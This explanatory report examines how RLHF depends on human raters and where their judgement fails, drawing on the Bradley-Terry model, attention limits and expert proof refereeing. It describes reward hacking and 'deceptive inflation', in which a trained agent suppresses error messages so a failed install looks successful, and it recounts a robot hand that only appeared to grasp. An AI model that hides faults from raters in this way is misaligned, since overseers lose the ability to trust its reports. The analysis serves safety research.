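# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and the limits of human evaluation

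## How are language models trained on human judgements?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people rate highly. A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. At that point it continues documents, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. A second stage, post-training, turns it into an assistant. RLHF became a standard part of post-training after OpenAI used it in 2022 to build InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that follows instructions.

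Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) suits tasks where nobody can write down a formula for success. Most people who read two letters of condolence, for example, can say which they prefer, even though they have no formula for a good one. RLHF turns many such preferences into a training signal. The preferences come from raters, who are either paid annotators or users who click a button to approve an answer. The model learns about quality in this way only through raters' judgements, and raters can reward only what they notice.

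### One prompt through the pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT. Annotators first wrote good answers to thousands of prompts like "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", and the language model learned to imitate them. This produced the starting model for the comparison stage.

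The starting model gives every possible answer to the career prompt some probability, so researchers call the model in training a policy, meaning a distribution over answers to each prompt. Developers draw two answers from it. Suppose answer A proposes five concrete steps, such as asking for a transfer to another project, while answer B offers five kind but general encouragements. A rater reads both and picks A. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for this work using a screening test, and collected rankings on about 33,000 prompts. To save time, they had each rater rank between four and nine answers at once, since a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise picks.

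People cannot rate every answer that a model produces in training. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper that established the method in its present form, dealt with this by fitting a second model to a limited number of human picks and letting it stand in for the raters. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the score r. The link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

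P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater will prefer either one is 50%. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Adding ten points to every score would not change the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters choose at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes even when one option is clearly better. This assumption limits the predicted chance to at most 95%.

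In the last step the policy writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. No person reads these answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the quantity that training maximises as

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the answers y that the policy π gives to a prompt x. The second is a penalty for differing from the starting model π₀. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Each answer has a ratio, its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the starting model. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the answers that the trained policy gives. If training has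 changed nothing, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. An answer that has become ten times as probable enters the average as the logarithm of 10, about 2.3.

The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was fitted on. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that the penalty keeps the policy's answers varied, whereas a policy trained on reward alone could end up repeating a few high-scoring ones.

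The number β is the optimisation strength, and a large β makes straying cheap. The ideal solution has a simple form: multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(βr), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. If A outscores B by 1, training at β = 1 multiplies the odds of A against B by about 2.7. At β = 5 it multiplies them by about 148. (Ouyang and colleagues, like Rafailov and colleagues, attach the letter β to the penalty itself, so a large β in their papers means weak optimisation.)

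Direct preference optimisation, the method Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy directly on raters' choices between answers, without a separate reward model. It calculates an answer's reward from how much more probable the policy makes that answer than the starting model does. The method still relies on human comparisons, so it does not correct for anything the raters overlooked.

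RLHF worked very well on InstructGPT, judging by raters' preferences. Ouyang and colleagues' raters preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to those from GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the GPT-3 with 175 billion. Some of the gain was in accuracy. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the source text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers included invented material, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. Raters can check for invented material by comparing an answer with the source text.

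### True quality, human rating, learned reward

Each answer to the career prompt has a true quality, a rating from a human, and a learned reward, which is the reward model's prediction of how good raters will find the answer. Training acts only on the learned reward. Two gaps separate this reward from true quality, because raters can misjudge an answer and the reward model can mispredict their ratings.

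One gap lies between the learned reward and human ratings, because the reward model learns from a finite sample of choices and imitates them imperfectly. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, fitted reward models to four of the groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of unfamiliar raters 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for raters whose choices they had been fitted on. Two raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the reward model predicted a stranger's choice nearly as well as another rater would have. More comparisons and better fitting narrow the gap, as does collecting fresh comparisons during training. Christiano and colleagues found that fresh comparisons kept the policy from exploiting weak spots in the learned reward. Such exploitation is one form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without raising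 the true quality it stands for.

The other gap is between human ratings and true quality. A rater can check that answer A contains five sensible-sounding ideas, but can't tell whether any of them would restore the enthusiasm of the person who asked. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters, who had not written the prompts, may have misread what users wanted. Ratings also depend on the instructions raters receive. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because that was what the researchers really cared about.

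Averaging over many comparisons reduces errors that differ from one rater to the next, so a reward model can be more consistent than any single rater. But more data of the same kind does not correct errors that raters share. If an invented reference impresses nearly all raters, further comparisons will only reinforce the reward model's tendency to score invented references highly. Even a reward model that predicted human ratings perfectly would reproduce these shared errors. High agreement between raters therefore does not prove that their ratings are accurate.

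OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the method, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects while people judged it from video. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The reward model had predicted the raters' judgements correctly, because the clips did look like grasping to them. Collecting more ratings of clips from the same camera would have reinforced this behaviour. The researchers instead improved the ratings by drawing thick white lines into the scene so that raters could judge depth.

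RLHF can select for true quality only to the extent that differences in quality affect raters' choices. Each rater, with a given amount of time and a given set of tools, has an evaluation limit, a level of difficulty beyond which they cannot tell a better answer from a worse one. Past that limit, the rater's choice carries no information about which answer is better, and training favours whatever else influenced the rater, such as length, confidence or a pleasing tone.

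This limit on raters' judgement does not necessarily limit how well a model can perform. Raters can often recognise good work that they could not produce, so a model trained on their choices may outperform them at the task. Giving raters more time, more expertise or better tools can also raise the limit.

### How the argument developed, 2017 to 2023

Christiano and colleagues designed the method in 2017 for tasks in which people can recognise the behaviour they want but can't demonstrate it. In their best-known example, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. Nobody could steer the robot through a backflip by hand, but anyone can judge which of two short clips looks more like one. The robot learned from about 900 of these judgements, which took one person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, but it produced a clumsier flip. In several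 Atari games, agents trained on human feedback scored above human level. Yet OpenAI warned in its announcement that performance was "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition" about what looks correct, and that people with a poor grasp of a task might give less helpful feedback.

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by where a training signal could come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can judge whether a car is being driven well. They saw no usable source for tasks "beyond human scale", such as running economic policy or securing a large computer network, because one person cannot take in enough of the situation to judge what an agent is doing, and waiting years to see how the economy turns out is too slow to learn from.

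In 2018, Christiano and colleagues worried that developers would train AI on a stand-in that people can measure, such as user satisfaction. They argued that an agent trained hard on user satisfaction might keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Their experiments used small algorithmic puzzles to try out a remedy, in which a person breaks a hard question into easier ones and gets AI help with the parts. The experiments did not test whether agents would deceive or manipulate users.

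By 2023, RLHF had moved from simulated robots to the main commercial chatbots. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) surveys the method's known problems and divides them into tractable ones, which better practice within RLHF could address, and fundamental ones, which would take a method other than RLHF to overcome. Carelessness, fatigue and haste among raters count as tractable, as does the robot hand example, in which raters saw too little of the scene.

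"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" classes several problems as fundamental, and two of them form the thesis of this report. First, people cannot evaluate performance on difficult tasks well, even with full information and plenty of time. Second, people can be misled, and since the reward model learns from their approval, a policy can earn reward for output that raters approve of but that isn't good.

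Casper and colleagues concede that the line between tractable and fundamental problems is not sharp, and their robot hand example shows why. They note that limits on time and attention can hide information from a rater as effectively as a bad camera angle. Whether a failure is tractable therefore depends on how much time and help a developer will pay for. Even so, collecting more ratings will not teach a model to avoid a flaw that the raters cannot see.

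### What part human ratings play now

Post-training no longer relies only on human judgements, and some developers use AI raters. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes Constitutional AI as a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles, and training uses those critiques in place of human comparisons. This reduces human labelling but makes the model's behaviour depend on the quality of the principles. For mathematics and programming, developers increasingly use verifiable rewards, which replace judgement with an automatic check such as a unit test or a proof checker.

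Neither has replaced human ratings. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study with authors at Anthropic, write that post-training has moved well beyond human feedback alone and often includes synthetic data generated from written specifications, but that human feedback "continues to play a central role". According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most providers still depend heavily on RLHF. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, say that reliance on it is growing because many realistic language tasks have no dependable automatic check. They are proposing a new variant of RLHF, so they have some interest in its importance, but their reason is sound, since no unit test exists for a task like the career prompt.

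Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, reports that the company engages workers through data platforms to help improve its models, with tasks that include "preference selection". The company also used synthetic data from other models and aimed post-training at the values in a written constitution. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data among the material used in reinforcement learning, but does not specify whether people or models supplied the preferences. It adds that chats may be used for training when a user sends feedback, for instance with the thumbs buttons.

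Neither the summary nor the system card's account of training gives the share of the training signal that comes from people. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* also finds that providers disclose little about how they carry out this training. Outsiders can establish that human ratings still shape current models, but not by how much.

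## What does a rating teach when the rater cannot see the difference?

Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and a rater who knows no pharmacology compares two answers. If both answers give the same correct warning in different words, the rater has no good reason to prefer either, so a large group of such raters would split about evenly. If one answer gives the warning and the other wrongly calls the combination safe, following the wrong answer could kill the user. But because both answers read well, the raters may again split about evenly.

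Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, offers a mathematical model of how such different comparisons can produce the same split. For a choice between answers A and B, the model is

log-odds of choosing A = η + a·Δ

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B. They are 0 when the chances are equal, positive when raters favour A and negative when they favour B. Δ is the true quality of A minus the true quality of B, and Xing takes true quality to be the verdict that a rater would reach after working through everything relevant. The attention multiplier a measures how strongly this difference shows in the choice. At a = 0 it does not show at all. The default η is the pull of everything else, such as an answer's position on the screen, its length or its confident tone. (Xing writes the attention multiplier as β, which has nothing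 to do with optimisation strength.)

The equation draws on rational inattention, the economic theory that people gather information only as far as the effort seems worthwhile. A person weighs the benefit of choosing well against the effort required for each unit of information, and the attention multiplier, a, equals 1 divided by that effort. If checking an answer takes twice as much effort, the real difference counts half as much. Raters can easily see that an answer is incoherent or ignores an instruction, but checking a chain of factual claims takes far more effort. Xing calls the model a "reduced form", meaning that the theory motivates the equation but yields it exactly only under special conditions. In practice, a reflects skill as well as effort, so a low value does not imply a lazy rater.

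### Close answers and hidden differences

The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which η is 0 and a is 1 in every comparison. The table shows what happens in other cases when A is the better answer. A negative default pulls the rater towards B.

| True difference Δ | Attention a | Default η | Raters choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 52.5% |
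| 1 | 1 | −0.2 | 69% |
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 47.5% |

A comparison can be hard because the answers are close (Δ = 0.1, with raters paying full attention) or because the difference is hidden (Δ = 1, a = 0.1). In both cases, raters choose A 52.5% of the time, and Bradley-Terry fitting converts that into a score difference of 0.1. This is correct for the close answers but only a tenth of the true difference for the two medicines, so a reward model fitted to these choices would score the dangerous answer almost as highly as the safe one.

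Developers also need more labels when a difference is hard for raters to see. Xing proves that the number of labels needed to tell which answer is better grows as 1/(a²Δ²), so a tenfold drop in attention, a, means about 100 times as many labels. To keep the chance of error at 5% when Δ is 1, a developer needs at least 4 labels if a is 1 and at least 325 if a is 0.1, while no number is enough if a is 0. Both minimums hold for any statistical method, and a simple count of votes needs more.

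A default can teach the reward model the wrong ranking as well as slow its learning. Suppose that the wrong answer about the medicines sounds more reassuring, which gives it a pull of 0.2. Raters who pay full attention still choose the safe answer 69% of the time. At a = 0.1, however, the pull outweighs the visible part of the difference, and raters choose the dangerous answer 52.5% of the time. The worse answer wins a majority whenever the pull towards it exceeds a·Δ, so a mild liking for reassurance does little harm unless raters see little or none of the difference. In that case, collecting more labels only reinforces the reward model's wrong ranking.

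These results complicate a common way of reducing the number of labels needed, which is to ask raters about the pairs where the reward model is least certain which option is better. OpenAI's 2017 system chose pairs of video clips this way. The approach is sensible when the uncertainty comes from having too few labels. In the Bradley-Terry model, a label carries the most information when raters are about equally likely to choose either option. In Xing's model, that information shrinks by a factor of a², so at a = 0.1 a label from an evenly split pair carries at most a hundredth of the usual information. A developer could spend much of a labelling budget on pairs that look uncertain only because raters are missing a difference between the options.

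### Can a crowd see what its members miss?

Developers can ask many raters instead of one, and crowds often judge better than their individual members, but majority voting amplifies the raters' average tendency whether it is right or wrong. If 1,001 raters choose independently and each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time, but this falls to about 0.1% if each is right only 45% of the time.

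In the medicines example, raters without a default each pick the safe answer 52.5% of the time, and a majority vote of 1,001 raters is right about 94% of the time. A small pull towards reassurance is enough to make the majority wrong about 94% of the time. A developer cannot tell from the vote count which of these situations they are in.

When raters can't see a difference, their expertise matters much more than their number, and adding a few experts to the crowd may not be enough to correct the majority. Suppose 50 of the 1,001 raters are pharmacists who always choose the safe answer, and the other 951 are right 45% of the time. The majority is still wrong about 93% of the time. Pharmacists would have to make up around 9% of the crowd for the majority to be more likely right than wrong, although any one of them could have chosen the safe answer alone.

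These figures also assume that raters err independently, which overstates the majority's accuracy when raters are more often right than wrong. Raters who read the same two answers tend to be misled by the same features, and if they all follow the same cue, 1,001 ratings provide little more information than one.

### Correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model can produce the wrong ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true qualities of 2, 1 and 0. There is no default, and raters compare each pair equally often but pay more attention to some pairs than others. The table uses one of the settings for which Xing confirms the result, and its last column comes from solving the Bradley-Terry fit for that setting.

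| Comparison | True difference Δ | Attention a | Raters choose the better answer | Fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B against C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

Most raters prefer the better answer in every row. But the fitted scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so a policy trained on them would learn to prefer B to A, the best answer.

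A reward model gives each answer a single score, so the differences between scores have to add up. The raters' log-odds are 0.4 for A over B and 2.0 for B over C, so the log-odds for A over C should be 2.4, but they are 0.4. No three scores can reproduce all of these choices, so the fitted scores are a compromise. When every pair comes up equally often, the answer with the most wins overall gets the highest score. That answer is B, which wins only 40% of its comparisons with A but beats C so often that it wins 64% overall, compared with 60% for A.

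B gains because C's faults are easy to see next to it. Perhaps B and C follow the same outline, so a mistake in C stands out, while A takes an unfamiliar approach that raters struggle to compare with either. If raters were equally attentive to all three pairs, the ranking would be correct, because scaling every score by the same factor keeps them in the same order. The ranking also depends on how often each pair is compared. Even with these raters, a developer would get the correct ranking by asking about A and B far more often than about the other pairs.

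Xing's example shows that checking the majorities one by one is not enough to validate a reward model fitted to them. The example is constructed and needs a tenfold spread in attention, so we cannot infer from it how often such reversals occur in real reward models.

### Choices alone cannot separate quality from attention

Choices alone do not contain enough information to estimate attention and defaults along with quality, even with a more flexible model than Bradley-Terry. Suppose that raters choose answer A over answer B 52.5% of the time, so that the log-odds are 0.1. The equation gives this value if A is slightly better (Δ = 0.1) and raters paid full attention. It also gives this value if A is much better (Δ = 1) but they noticed little of the difference (a = 0.1), or if A is much worse (Δ = −1), they noticed equally little, and a default of 0.2 drew them to it.

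Xing proves this in general. For any assignment of qualities to the answers, some set of defaults will make it fit the observed choices perfectly. Ruling out defaults helps only partly, since any scores that agree with the majority on each pair will still fit if attention varies in the right way. Neither a larger reward model nor more labels of the same kind will solve the problem, because all these explanations predict the same labels. A developer has to get information from outside the choices, for example by giving some raters much more time and seeing whether their verdicts change.

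Response times may also carry information about the size of a difference, and Xing examines this in an existing dataset from a visual task. Twenty-five participants made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference in closeness was known. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time gave 0.035 bits. That is still very little, but it can add up over many choices.

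The same data support two other parts of the model. The effect of a given gap on choices varied sixfold between participants, and such uneven attention can distort a fitted ranking. When participants looked at one bar for a second longer than the other, the log-odds of choosing it were 0.91 higher, about the same increase as for one full step in true quality. Xing notes that the direction of cause is unclear, since people may look longer at an option they are already leaning towards.

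The bar comparisons don't show whether response times can reveal a difference between texts that the rater missed. Both bars were fully visible, so choices were hard because the gap was small. A rater who overlooks an invented reference may choose quickly and confidently, and the speed would then look like evidence that the comparison was easy.

Xing's other test uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and pick the better one. If each model had a single underlying score, the log-odds would add up around every loop of models, which they failed to do for A, B and C. Xing took 57,477 comparisons, dropped the ties and kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds could not come from any set of single scores. In simulations where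 single scores were exactly right, chance produced an average of 2.5%, and fewer than 1% of the simulations reached the share found in the real votes.

Single scores therefore come close to describing these votes, but not exactly. The best set of scores loses only 0.0034 bits per comparison, and part of that loss is sampling noise. The result also weakens when Xing counts ties as half a win for each side; chance alone would then produce a result at least this strong 6% of the time. Inattention is only one possible cause. The votes pool many prompts and many people, and Xing acknowledges that voters who want different things from an answer can create the same pattern even when they pay full attention.

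More seriously, the test cannot detect a default that everyone shares. If all voters pay the same attention and give the same bonus to a polished format, single scores will fit their votes perfectly, but each score will equal quality plus any bonus for polish. Xing's model is the work of a single author and rests on two datasets collected for other purposes, neither of which records when a rater overlooked a flaw in an answer. The model is useful mainly for showing which conclusions choices alone can support.

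### When part of the work is out of sight

More attention helps only if the rater can see the evidence. The people who judged OpenAI's simulated robot hand could not have told a real grasp from an apparent one, however long they watched. In the attention model, *a* was close to 0 for that difference until the researchers added white lines, which raised it.

Chatbot users are often in the same position. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that people approve ChatGPT's answers without seeing the web pages it consulted. As models do longer tasks with more software tools, raters see a shrinking share of the work. In the paper's model of RLHF, the rater sees an observation, such as a log file, forms a belief about what the agent probably did, and rates the quality they expect given that belief. The policy with the highest learned reward is then the one whose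 work looks best to the rater, whatever its true quality.

Lang and colleagues measure two errors. The overestimation error is the amount by which the rater rates a piece of work above its true quality, and the underestimation error is the amount by which the rater rates it below. They use these errors to define two failures, both relative to the policy that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation** occurs when a policy looks better to the rater than the best policy does and has a higher average overestimation error. It hides faults.
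- **Overjustification** occurs when a policy has lower true quality than the best policy and a lower average underestimation error. It spends something of value on being seen to do well.

They then prove that if RLHF leads to a policy that is not truly best, and the truly best policy is not one that RLHF favours, the resulting policy must show at least one of these failures. Apparent quality minus true quality equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. Switching from the best policy to the one RLHF favours raises apparent quality and lowers true quality. This difference therefore grows, so overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall.

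A policy can learn to hide its faults when the rater sees only a log of its work. For example, an agent might have to install a graphics card driver and then CUDA, a package for running programs on the card. The agent can add a short instruction that discards error messages. If the CUDA installation then fails, the log contains nothing about CUDA, and the rater cannot tell whether the installation failed or the agent never tried it. A rater who thinks concealment unlikely will rate this log above one with an error message, so the learned reward will favour discarding error messages.

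Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. Spending fifteen minutes on last week's work would leave time to plan the next steps. A student who spends the whole hour proving how hard they worked keeps the adviser very well informed but leaves no time for planning.

Their software version of this involves installing NumPy, a Python library. A successful installation normally leaves no message, which the user prefers. The agent can also print a long, detailed log or skip the installation. RLHF favours the long log if the rater suspects that an empty log means the agent did nothing, and favours skipping the work if the rater trusts that an empty log means success. As long as the rater prefers an empty log to an error message, RLHF never favours the quiet installation that the user wants, because it sometimes fails and prints an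 error, while skipping always leaves the log empty. Telling raters to be more or less suspicious would only replace one failure with the other.

The first failure counts as deceptive because Lang and colleagues use a definition that covers any systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Training can produce such behavior without the agent planning or intending to deceive anyone.

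The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, a rater whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model given their beliefs, and observations that depend on events in a fixed way. Lang and colleagues consider this model of the rater optimistic, since real people make further mistakes. The theorem concerns the policy that training would reach if it worked perfectly, and it doesn't estimate how common or how harmful either failure is. In the accompanying experiments, which used tiny simulated tasks and simulated raters, the agent switched between honest and misleading behaviour almost exactly where the theory predicted.

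Hidden information does not always cause these failures. A rater who knew exactly how often the agent hides its errors, and who reasoned perfectly from that, would mark down empty logs by the right amount, so average ratings would match average true quality. Lang and colleagues treat this case as unrealistic, but it shows that the failures come from the rater's false beliefs about the agent's behaviour.

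### Correcting for what raters believe

If false beliefs cause the problem, a developer who knew those beliefs might be able to undo some of it. Lang and Forré (2025) explain the idea with the robot hand in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. The hand hovered in front of the object, but the rater believed it was grasping the object. Ordinary RLHF treats approval of the clip as approval of hovering. Developers who know what the rater believed can infer from the same approval that people value grasping, and can reward real grasps.

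Lang and Forré describe each piece of work by a list of features the rater cares about. Its true quality is the sum of its features' values, each weighted by how strongly the feature is present. The rating is the same sum, but weighted by how strongly the rater believes each feature is present. Developers know the rating and want to find the values.

One of their examples describes computer code by four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Suppose a rater sees several programs and gives one a +1 purely because it is valid, missing that it has a vulnerability. If the rater notices no vulnerability in the other programs either, the ratings contain no information about how much people dislike vulnerabilities. A reward function that favors vulnerabilities fits the ratings just as well as one that penalizes them.

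The rater then sees another valid program with a vulnerability, notices the flaw this time, and rates the program −2. The two programs have the same features, and their ratings differ only because the rater overlooked the flaw in the first, so the difference of −3 must be the value of a vulnerability. A developer who knows what the rater missed can use that value to lower the first program's score from +1 to −2.

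Lang and Forré prove a general condition under which ratings determine the true quality of every possible piece of work. They represent each piece as a list of numbers, one for the strength of each feature. The condition holds if every list that can really occur is a weighted sum of lists that the rater believed they were seeing. Roughly, the rater has to recognise every relevant feature in enough different combinations to isolate its value, but need not recognise it in every piece. Prior knowledge can fill some gaps. For instance, if developers already know that the values of two features are exact opposites, they need to learn only one of those values.

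In some cases, even perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs is not enough to infer what the rater values. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent was discarding error messages. We therefore cannot tell from ratings of that log how the rater would value each case, and a reward that favours discarding errors is still consistent with all the rater's choices. Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four versions of their installation tasks. The corrected method found the best policy in three versions, while ordinary RLHF never did. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings in that version did not determine which policy was best.

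To correct scores this way, developers must know which features raters care about, what each rater believed about each piece of work, and which features the work really had. For the vulnerable program, a person or a tool has to find the vulnerability that the rater missed. A developer who could reliably find it could simply tell the rater. The correction would still save labour, because developers could use a few well-informed ratings to correct the scores from many poorly informed ones, but they would need a way to detect what those raters missed.

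Lang and colleagues prove that, where the ratings do determine the answer, a small error in what developers assume the rater believes causes only a small error in the inferred quality. Lang and Forré show that developers do not need the rater's exact list of features. A richer description will do if it can express everything that the rater's features and beliefs can express, and if the ratings still leave no ambiguity under it. They suggest building such a description from the internal workings of a large AI model. They are optimistic because of research with sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity down into features that people can often interpret. They call the proposal preliminary, and their paper is purely theoretical.

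Lang and colleagues also mention options that do not require modeling anyone's beliefs. Developers could combine many cheap ratings based on partial information with a few expensive ones from raters who inspect everything the agent did. Raters could also question the agent about what they did not see. Questioning would help only if the agent's answers reflected what it knows, and Lang and colleagues describe getting such answers as an unsolved problem.

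## How well do people judge the answers of current models?

To measure how often raters are right, researchers need a way to determine an answer's quality without relying on those raters. The clearest cases are in mathematics, where many questions have a single correct answer. For a literature review or advice to someone in distress, researchers can usually measure only whether raters agree with each other, and raters who agree may all be wrong.

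### Votes on right and wrong answers

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 votes cast on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) from April to July 2025. The votes cover 53 models, and visitors could choose a winner, a tie or "both bad".

Jung and colleagues selected 2,773 mathematical prompts with a definite answer. They asked two AI models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, whether each of the two responses to a prompt was correct, and kept the 2,143 cases in which the two models agreed. Both responses were right in 67% of these cases. In 23%, or about 490 cases, only one response was right, and voters chose it 74% of the time. Their mistakes involved complex formulas and calculations that demand precision, such as discounts, taxes and square roots.

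Voters would also produce the 74% figure if 48% of them always spotted the error and the rest guessed at random. It isn't clear whether the other 26% all preferred the wrong answer or some voted for a tie.

The 74% is only as reliable as the two AI judges, and Jung and colleagues report no human check of their verdicts on the mathematics. If both judges swapped the right and wrong responses in 5% of the pairs, and voters' mistakes were unrelated to the judges', the voters' real accuracy would be about 77%. But the mistakes may well be related, since a wrong answer that convinces a person may also convince an AI judge, and in that case 74% is too high.

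The choice of cases probably also inflates the voters' measured accuracy. Jung and colleagues dropped 630 cases because the AI judges disagreed, and those questions are likely to be harder than the rest. Some voters knew the answer before they asked. The question of how many r's are in "strawberry", which people use to test models, appears 205 times in the full set of votes. The 74% is therefore the voters' accuracy on fairly easy questions, and accuracy on harder ones could be much lower.

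An answer key written by people would not necessarily have been more reliable. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed its own FrontierMath benchmark of 350 difficult mathematics problems and found errors in 42% of them, according to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026). It revised 135 problems and removed 12.

When both responses were right, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time, or in about 800 votes. A reward model fitted to these votes would therefore be trained on more choices between two correct answers than between a correct and a wrong one. Some of the 800 votes presumably went to a clearer explanation, which is a real difference in quality, but others may be arbitrary. In more than 1,000 conversations the prompt was only a greeting such as "hi there", and voters chose a winner 79% of the time even though many of the replies barely differed.

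### Experts refereeing proofs

Specialists can judge work that most visitors to a website could not. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four AI systems on ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. The organisers recruited 30 specialists to referee the 39 resulting proofs, mostly at a two-day meeting in June 2026. Each proof could be up to 12 pages long and went to two or three referees, who did not know which system had written it. Each referee had to read about three proofs on average.

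Referees rated each proof as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection. Some were unsure how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The editors told them to count a revision as minor if a mathematician in the field could fix the error so reliably that nobody would need to check the correction.

The referees caught errors that a layperson could not have seen. One system's proof cited a theorem from an earlier paper by the problem's author. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement the system had to prove. All three referees noticed this. Another proof relied on a false lemma, and the referees constructed a counterexample to it. They also raised at least one false alarm, over an unclear step that followed directly from a textbook formula.

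The referees in *First Proof Second Batch* did not always agree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used proofs from that project to test automatic proof checkers. It excluded one system whose proofs were full of errors, which left 29 or 30, and then kept only the 16 on which the referees agreed. But the referees sometimes differed only over whether a correct proof needed minor revisions, so disagreement doesn't always mean that someone missed an error.

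First Proof tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, in its third batch in October 2026. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that referees passed its solutions to seven of the ten problems and passed nine by ProofCouncil, a system from an academic team. Solutions could pass with small errors that were easy to correct. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), blank solutions scored zero and incorrect ones could score below zero, so a system could lose points for making referees read a bad proof.

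These scores treat the referees' verdicts as the truth, so a false proof that fooled every referee would count as a success. First Proof's results therefore do not give a false positive rate for the strongest current systems, meaning the share of their wrong answers that raters accept as correct. The organisers could estimate this rate by adding proofs with known errors and counting how many the referees passed. That estimate might still understate the rate for new work, because First Proof's referees could compare each submission with a human proof.

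Raters' own doubts are a poor measure of how well they judge. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of AI-written proofs graded by people, judges could abstain if they lacked the expertise or found a proof too convoluted. Fewer than 3% of the proofs are flagged for uncertainty, but judges had no reason to feel uncertain about errors they overlooked.

Proof checkers can replace line-by-line reading when a proof is written in a formal language. A mathematician must still confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out in a report on ten proofs by Astra. Someone also has to know whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in papers unknown to Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of these problems.

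First Proof's referees met a similar difficulty. Several solutions to one problem closely followed an earlier paper by the problem's author without crediting it, and some reused its labels. The referees recognised the borrowing, but one of them had evidently written that paper. A good mathematician from another field could have checked every step and still thought the argument was original.

### How close must an expert be to the topic?

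Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, studied how experts judge the long reports that AI systems write on scientific questions after searching the literature. They hired five experts, four with a PhD and one with a master's degree, and paid them $31 an hour on average. For each question, an expert read reports from three systems and ranked them, with ties allowed. This took 45 to 50 minutes, so each ranking cost about $25.

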